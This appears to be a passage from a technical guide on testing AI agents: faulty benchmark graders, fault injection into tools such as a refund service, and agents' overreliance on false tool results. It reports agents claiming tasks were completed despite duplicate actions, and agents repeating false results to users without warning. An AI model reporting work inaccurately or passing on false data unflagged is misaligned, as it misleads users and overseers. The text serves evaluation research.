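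With two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. To check whether its tests detect real bugs, the researchers collected 250 that developers had already fixed. A bug counted as detected if a new test failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one, and manual review confirmed that the test exposed the same fault. HarnessTester detected 43, compared with 15 for a version without the contract support and two for the best general-purpose test generators. It missed 83% of the bugs, even though it was given the function or class that contained each one.

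The researchers then ran it on recent versions of the agents and inspected every failing test by hand. They found 122 real bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the 88 by the time the paper was submitted. The researchers couldn't report another 11 because they were in Roo Code, whose closed repository no longer accepted reports. Developers therefore confirmed 90% of the 77 bugs that the researchers could report.

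Browser Use removes passwords and other secrets before it saves an agent's history, but a bug left them in the saved trace if they were in a list inside another list. HarnessTester built a valid history with a fake credential in such a list, saved it and found the credential in the file. A bug like this could leak customers' data from a company that stores traces for evaluation, even if the agent behaved well.

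### Testing the evaluation itself

The code that sets up tasks and scores runs can be faulty too. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark's hardest version and later 95%, with no change to the model. Kapoor (2025) describes the steps between the two scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

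| Harness | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own | original | 42% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | original | 78% |
| Claude Code | corrected by hand, with one broken task removed | 95% |

More than two-thirds of the rise came from the new harness, which Anthropic describes as less constrained. But Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% with CORE-Agent. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists one run for each, and the percentages imply 45 tasks, so the difference is only four tasks. Kapoor suggests that newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had begun to hinder more capable models, but he is not sure.

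The rest of the rise came from correcting the evaluation. The benchmark's designers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When the code gave the same number each time, the range had no width, so the grader rejected rounded answers. In Anthropic's example, the recorded answer was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. Other tasks had unclear instructions, and one needed a dataset that was no longer online. Few people had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because most runs failed for other reasons.

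For each task, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known working answer that should pass every grader. Unlike a reference path, it doesn't prescribe the agent's steps. If the reference solution fails, the task, the environment or the grader is at fault. Anthropic also advises suspecting the task first if a strong model fails all 100 of 100 attempts at it.

A grader that accepts one reference solution may still reject other correct answers. CORE-Bench's grader, for example, would have accepted 96.124991… but rejected 96.12. Anthropic gives two more examples. In some tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, agents had to write a script, and the tests checked for it in one particular place that the instructions didn't specify. In some tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agents were told to reach a certain score but the grader required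 them to exceed it, so agents that followed the instructions scored lower than agents that ignored the target.

A grader therefore needs several known answers, including some that it should reject. For Ana's request, the set might include:

| Known run | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The six-step script | pass | a broken task or grader |
| Eligibility check before the policy lookup | pass | an order of steps that the procedure doesn't require |
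| Reply with "€108" instead of "EUR 108.00" | pass | text matching that is too strict |
| Refund of EUR 120.00 | fail | a check that ignores the amount |
| No action at all | fail | the fault that let an empty agent pass τ-bench tasks |

Patodiya tested her own scoring program in this way, with 12 planted faults it should detect and 12 harmless changes it should accept. It accepted all the harmless changes but missed one fault, a swap of text between two documents, because it compared the documents' types and addresses but not their text. After she repaired the program, it classified all 24 new test cases correctly. When she rescored the original recordings, the number of cases in which the frameworks differed rose from 11 to 13.

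## Running the agent against failing tools

Testing `issue_refund` alone can show that it sometimes times out, but not how the agent responds. To find out, an engineer replaces the tool with a test double that fails in a known way, runs the agent and reads the trace. This technique is called fault injection. Researchers also used it to test judges, but here the agent is still running and can react to the fault.

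### Open and silent failures

In an open failure, the tool returns an error or doesn't answer in time. In a silent failure, it returns a normal-looking result that contains false data. "Silent" here describes the tool's response, whereas Mohammadi used it for faults that left the outcome intact. Either kind of failure can be permanent, or it can be transient, so that a second call works.

| | Transient | Permanent |
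|---|---|---|
| Open | `check_eligibility` times out once | `get_policy` no longer exists |
| Silent | `lookup_order` gives Ana's total as EUR −120.00 once | `lookup_order` gives this total every time |

An evaluator can then look for three things in the trace:

- Detection: the agent treats the result as a problem.
- Recovery: it still reaches the right outcome or, if that is impossible, stops and reports the problem.
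- Harmful repetition: it repeats a call that should take effect only once, such as a payment. Repeating a failed lookup is usually harmless.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured detection and recovery separately. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, attempted 24 tasks from BFCL, with at most one fault per run. A run counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model.

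| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| False value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

In the top row, which is the baseline for the others, two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of about 60% is close to normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. False values were the hardest to detect. They seldom changed the final state, partly because agents often only read them, but an agent can still do harm by repeating a false value to a customer.

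Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, but they did so with identical arguments after fewer than 2%. Counting runs of three or more calls is a poor measure of harm because it would miss a duplicate payment, which takes only two calls but is worse than ten lookups.

### A refund that times out

Suppose `issue_refund` pays Ana EUR 108.00 but the confirmation never arrives. The retailer uses the faulty version of the tool that allows partial refunds and checks each one against the full order total. Two agents have completed steps 0 to 3 correctly.

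| Step | Run J | Run K |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | `issue_refund(1042, 108.00)`: timeout | `issue_refund(1042, 108.00)`: timeout |
| 5 | `lookup_order(1042)`: one refund of EUR 108.00 | `issue_refund(1042, 108.00)`: refund made |
| 6 | tells Ana that it refunded EUR 108.00 | tells Ana that it refunded EUR 108.00 |
| Total paid | EUR 108.00 | EUR 216.00 |

The replies are identical, and both payments in Run K satisfy the approval and amount rules. A new trace rule would catch the mistake by requiring the agent to look up the order whenever a refund's result is unknown, before it requests another refund. The repeated-payment test from the tool's own suite would catch the flaw that let the second payment through, but it can't show which agents would request a repeated payment.

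Mohammadi's original tool rejects a second refund, so Run K would pass a state check with that tool, but the trace rule would still flag it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) likewise recommends measuring whether an agent reached the correct state safely. The rule needs one exception for retries with the same idempotency key, which are safe without a lookup.

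Looking up the order isn't always enough, because the first request may still be on its way to the bank. The lookup then shows no refund, the agent pays again, and Ana receives EUR 216.00 once the first payment arrives, although the agent obeyed the rule. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Until the late payment arrives, a delayed request looks the same to the agent as a lost one, so an agent that always pays again after a lost request must also pay again after a delayed one.

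Li tested nine models on simulated services such as email, ticketing and billing, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was still in progress, the six leading models duplicated it in 56% of runs.

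In a separate comparison of four models, agents could attach an idempotency key to any action that a repeated request might duplicate. This option reduced the duplicate rate for delayed requests from 61% to 9%. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Li's refund tool already ignored repeated requests, so these figures describe other actions, such as emails and posts. Across the experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

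The wording of a tool's description can affect whether an agent reuses the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna a second, unnecessary key. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the description called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

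### How often agents recover

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks using 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without a fault and with each of four types of fault: open and transient, open and permanent, silent and transient, and silent and permanent. A quarter of the tasks had no alternative route, so when a tool failed permanently, the agent had to stop and say so. They also tried a prompt that warned of tool failures and explained how to handle them. The table gives success rates for three models, without and then with the warning.

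| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, no warning | 77% | 71% | 70% |
| Open, transient | 49% → 76% | 60% → 65% | 68% → 71% |
| Open, permanent | 27% → 40% | 30% → 43% | 35% → 47% |
| Silent, transient | 6% → 28% | 7% → 43% | 12% → 26% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% → 25% | 9% → 34% | 10% → 20% |

Zhu and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate, the share of runs with a fault in which the agent retried successfully, found another route or rightly gave up. With the warning, the rate averaged 81% across the nine models for transient open failures but only about 28% for transient silent ones. For permanent failures, it averaged 38% when they were open and about 18% when they were silent. The average gap in recovery rate between open and silent failures was 37 percentage points.

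The model that wrote the silent faults had to choose errors that common sense would reveal, such as a negative price, so agents may do worse with subtler ones. Kraishan added a single line to the prompts of two Claude Haiku models asking them to check every result, but it had no measurable effect. ToolMaze's warning helped far more. It was also more specific, and ToolMaze's faults were easier to recognise.

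Some of ToolMaze's low scores may come from its harness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept them all in the history. The model could then proceed as if the other calls had run. This could affect clean runs too, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for comparisons between faults.

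*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added problems to existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench, either in the user's messages, such as contradictory instructions, or in the tools' results. Performance across 24 models fell by an average of 20.8%, apparently relative to their scores without these problems. GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench fell from 81% to 72% with faulty user messages and to 61% with faulty tool results.

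In AgentNoiseBench, calls that failed outright did more damage than false or incomplete results. This seems to contradict ToolMaze, but an agent can easily recognise an error message and still fail because it never gets the information it needs. Similarly, agents in Kraishan's experiment nearly always noticed the missing tool, yet it reduced recovery the most.

### Accepting false results

An agent may accept a tool's wrong answer even when its own answer is correct. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* with 14 models and three tools: web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They altered only the part of each tool's result that mattered for the answer. For example, search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one.

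The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent repeated the false content in its answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages for the more plausible errors.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
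| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Newer models also had this problem. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the false results, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

Adopting a search result can be reasonable, because a model can't know from memory whether a country has changed its leader since its training. The override rate doesn't remove this difficulty, because even when the remembered answer is right, the model can't tell whether it is out of date. Facts that can't change provide stronger evidence of a mistake. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several gave a different answer after reading altered search results. The models also had less excuse in the code experiment, because they could usually do the arithmetic themselves.

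In the code runs where two Qwen models adopted a false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. But across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results warned the user. An evaluator who counted doubts in the reasoning as successful detection would therefore overestimate how well the user was protected.

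Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced how often they adopted false ones, from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced the rate for search further, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the results were correct. A test of such a prompt therefore needs to include working tools as well as faulty ones.

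### When a fault test is valid evidence

If an agent repeats a false result, it may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, separate these explanations. To show that an agent relied on a fault despite contrary evidence, their method requires three things:

1. The fault took effect and the false result reached the agent.
2. The agent could have obtained reliable information that contradicted it before using the false fact.
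3. In the run being scored, that information did reach the agent before it first used the false fact.

Five models were tested on altered retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, in 1,191 runs. The first condition held in all but two runs. Cases were included only if they met the second condition. Whether the third held depended on what the agent chose to look up.

In one type of case, the airline's tool returned a success message for a reservation change it had not made. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. The table shows the first run of each case for three models.

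| Model | Runs | Relied on the false report | Saw the unchanged reservation before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 1 | 29 |

DeepSeek relied on the false report every time and never read the real reservation, so these runs can't show whether it would have ignored the reservation after reading it. A developer might fix the missing check by having the harness read the reservation back after every change, but that would not help an agent that sees the contradiction and disregards it.

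In other cases, the agent did disregard evidence. The researchers changed a return flight's date to one before the outbound flight. The contradiction was in the same tool result, but all 149 runs in the main analysis relied on the false date.

An agent can recognise an error too late to prevent its effects. In 27 runs of the reservation cases, the agent relied on the false report and saw the real reservation only afterwards. In 26 of these, it no longer endorsed the report by the end. If Ana's agent had already made a second payment, recognising the mistake would not recover the money.

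The evaluator also needs to know what would have happened without the fault. He et al. ran a faulty case only after the same model had solved the clean version. One success shows that the model can do the task, but not how reliably. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) instead estimates an injected error's effect by comparing the faulty run with a paired clean run of the same task. With several runs of each version, the effect is the difference between their failure rates, much as with the corrected steps in Run E.

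In Kraishan's results, 40.8% of runs with a renamed argument ended in a different state from the clean run, but so did 36.7% of runs without a fault. The estimated effect of renaming an argument is therefore about 4 percentage points.

For the refund timeout, the evaluator first has to check that the timeout reached the agent. Many client libraries retry failed calls automatically, so the harness may make a second payment without the model requesting it. In Li's experiments, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs without automatic retries, but in only 50% with them. The evaluator also has to confirm that the test double recorded the first payment and that `lookup_order` shows it. Otherwise, an agent that checks the order before retrying could still pay twice.

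The test also needs a second case, in which the tool times out without paying the refund. An agent that never retries will pass the first case but leave Ana without her refund in the second. Li used such pairs, with the same error message in both cases, and found that agents completed the task in 99% of runs where the failed request had not been carried out.

Judges are not yet reliable at scoring these distinctions. In one test, He et al. gave a judge a description of the planted fault and the evidence against it. The judge wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault. When the agent did rely on the fault, the judge found the exact step where this began in only 49% of runs. It apparently confused the presence of a fault with the agent's response to it.

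### How realistic the faults are

AgentNoiseBench is arguably the most realistic of these benchmarks, because Wang and colleagues derived its types of fault from large logs of users' interactions with agents. But a model then wrote the individual faults, using instructions tuned to make OpenAI's o3 fail while keeping the tasks solvable. The 20.8% drop is therefore a stress-test result and doesn't predict how much performance will fall in ordinary use.

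Natural faults can look quite different from injected ones. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) examined failed tool calls in benchmark runs without injected faults. Among failures of command-line tools, 53.3% came from errors in commands or scripts and 27.3% from missing files or other resources. Many of these failures were probably the agent's own mistakes, which a test that only simulates broken services would miss.

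Production records can show how often each failure occurs, how long it lasts and which failures happen together. A fault test measures how often the agent responds badly to a failure. Both rates are needed to estimate how often bad responses will happen in production. Suppose the retailer makes 10,000 refunds a month and 20 of them time out after the money has gone out. If the agent pays again in 18% of those cases and the tool allows it, the retailer would make three or four double payments a month on average.

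Error logs alone would be misleading, because silent failures leave no error message and a timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through. The retailer has to compare its logs with the bank's records to find out. An engineer can then remove the customer's personal details and turn a real failure into a repeatable test by giving the test double the same response, delay and database state.

Few developers seem to run tests like this. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those concern security. They add that current agent frameworks rarely provide a way to inject faults. At the refund desk, an engineer can work around this by putting the test double between the harness and the payment service.
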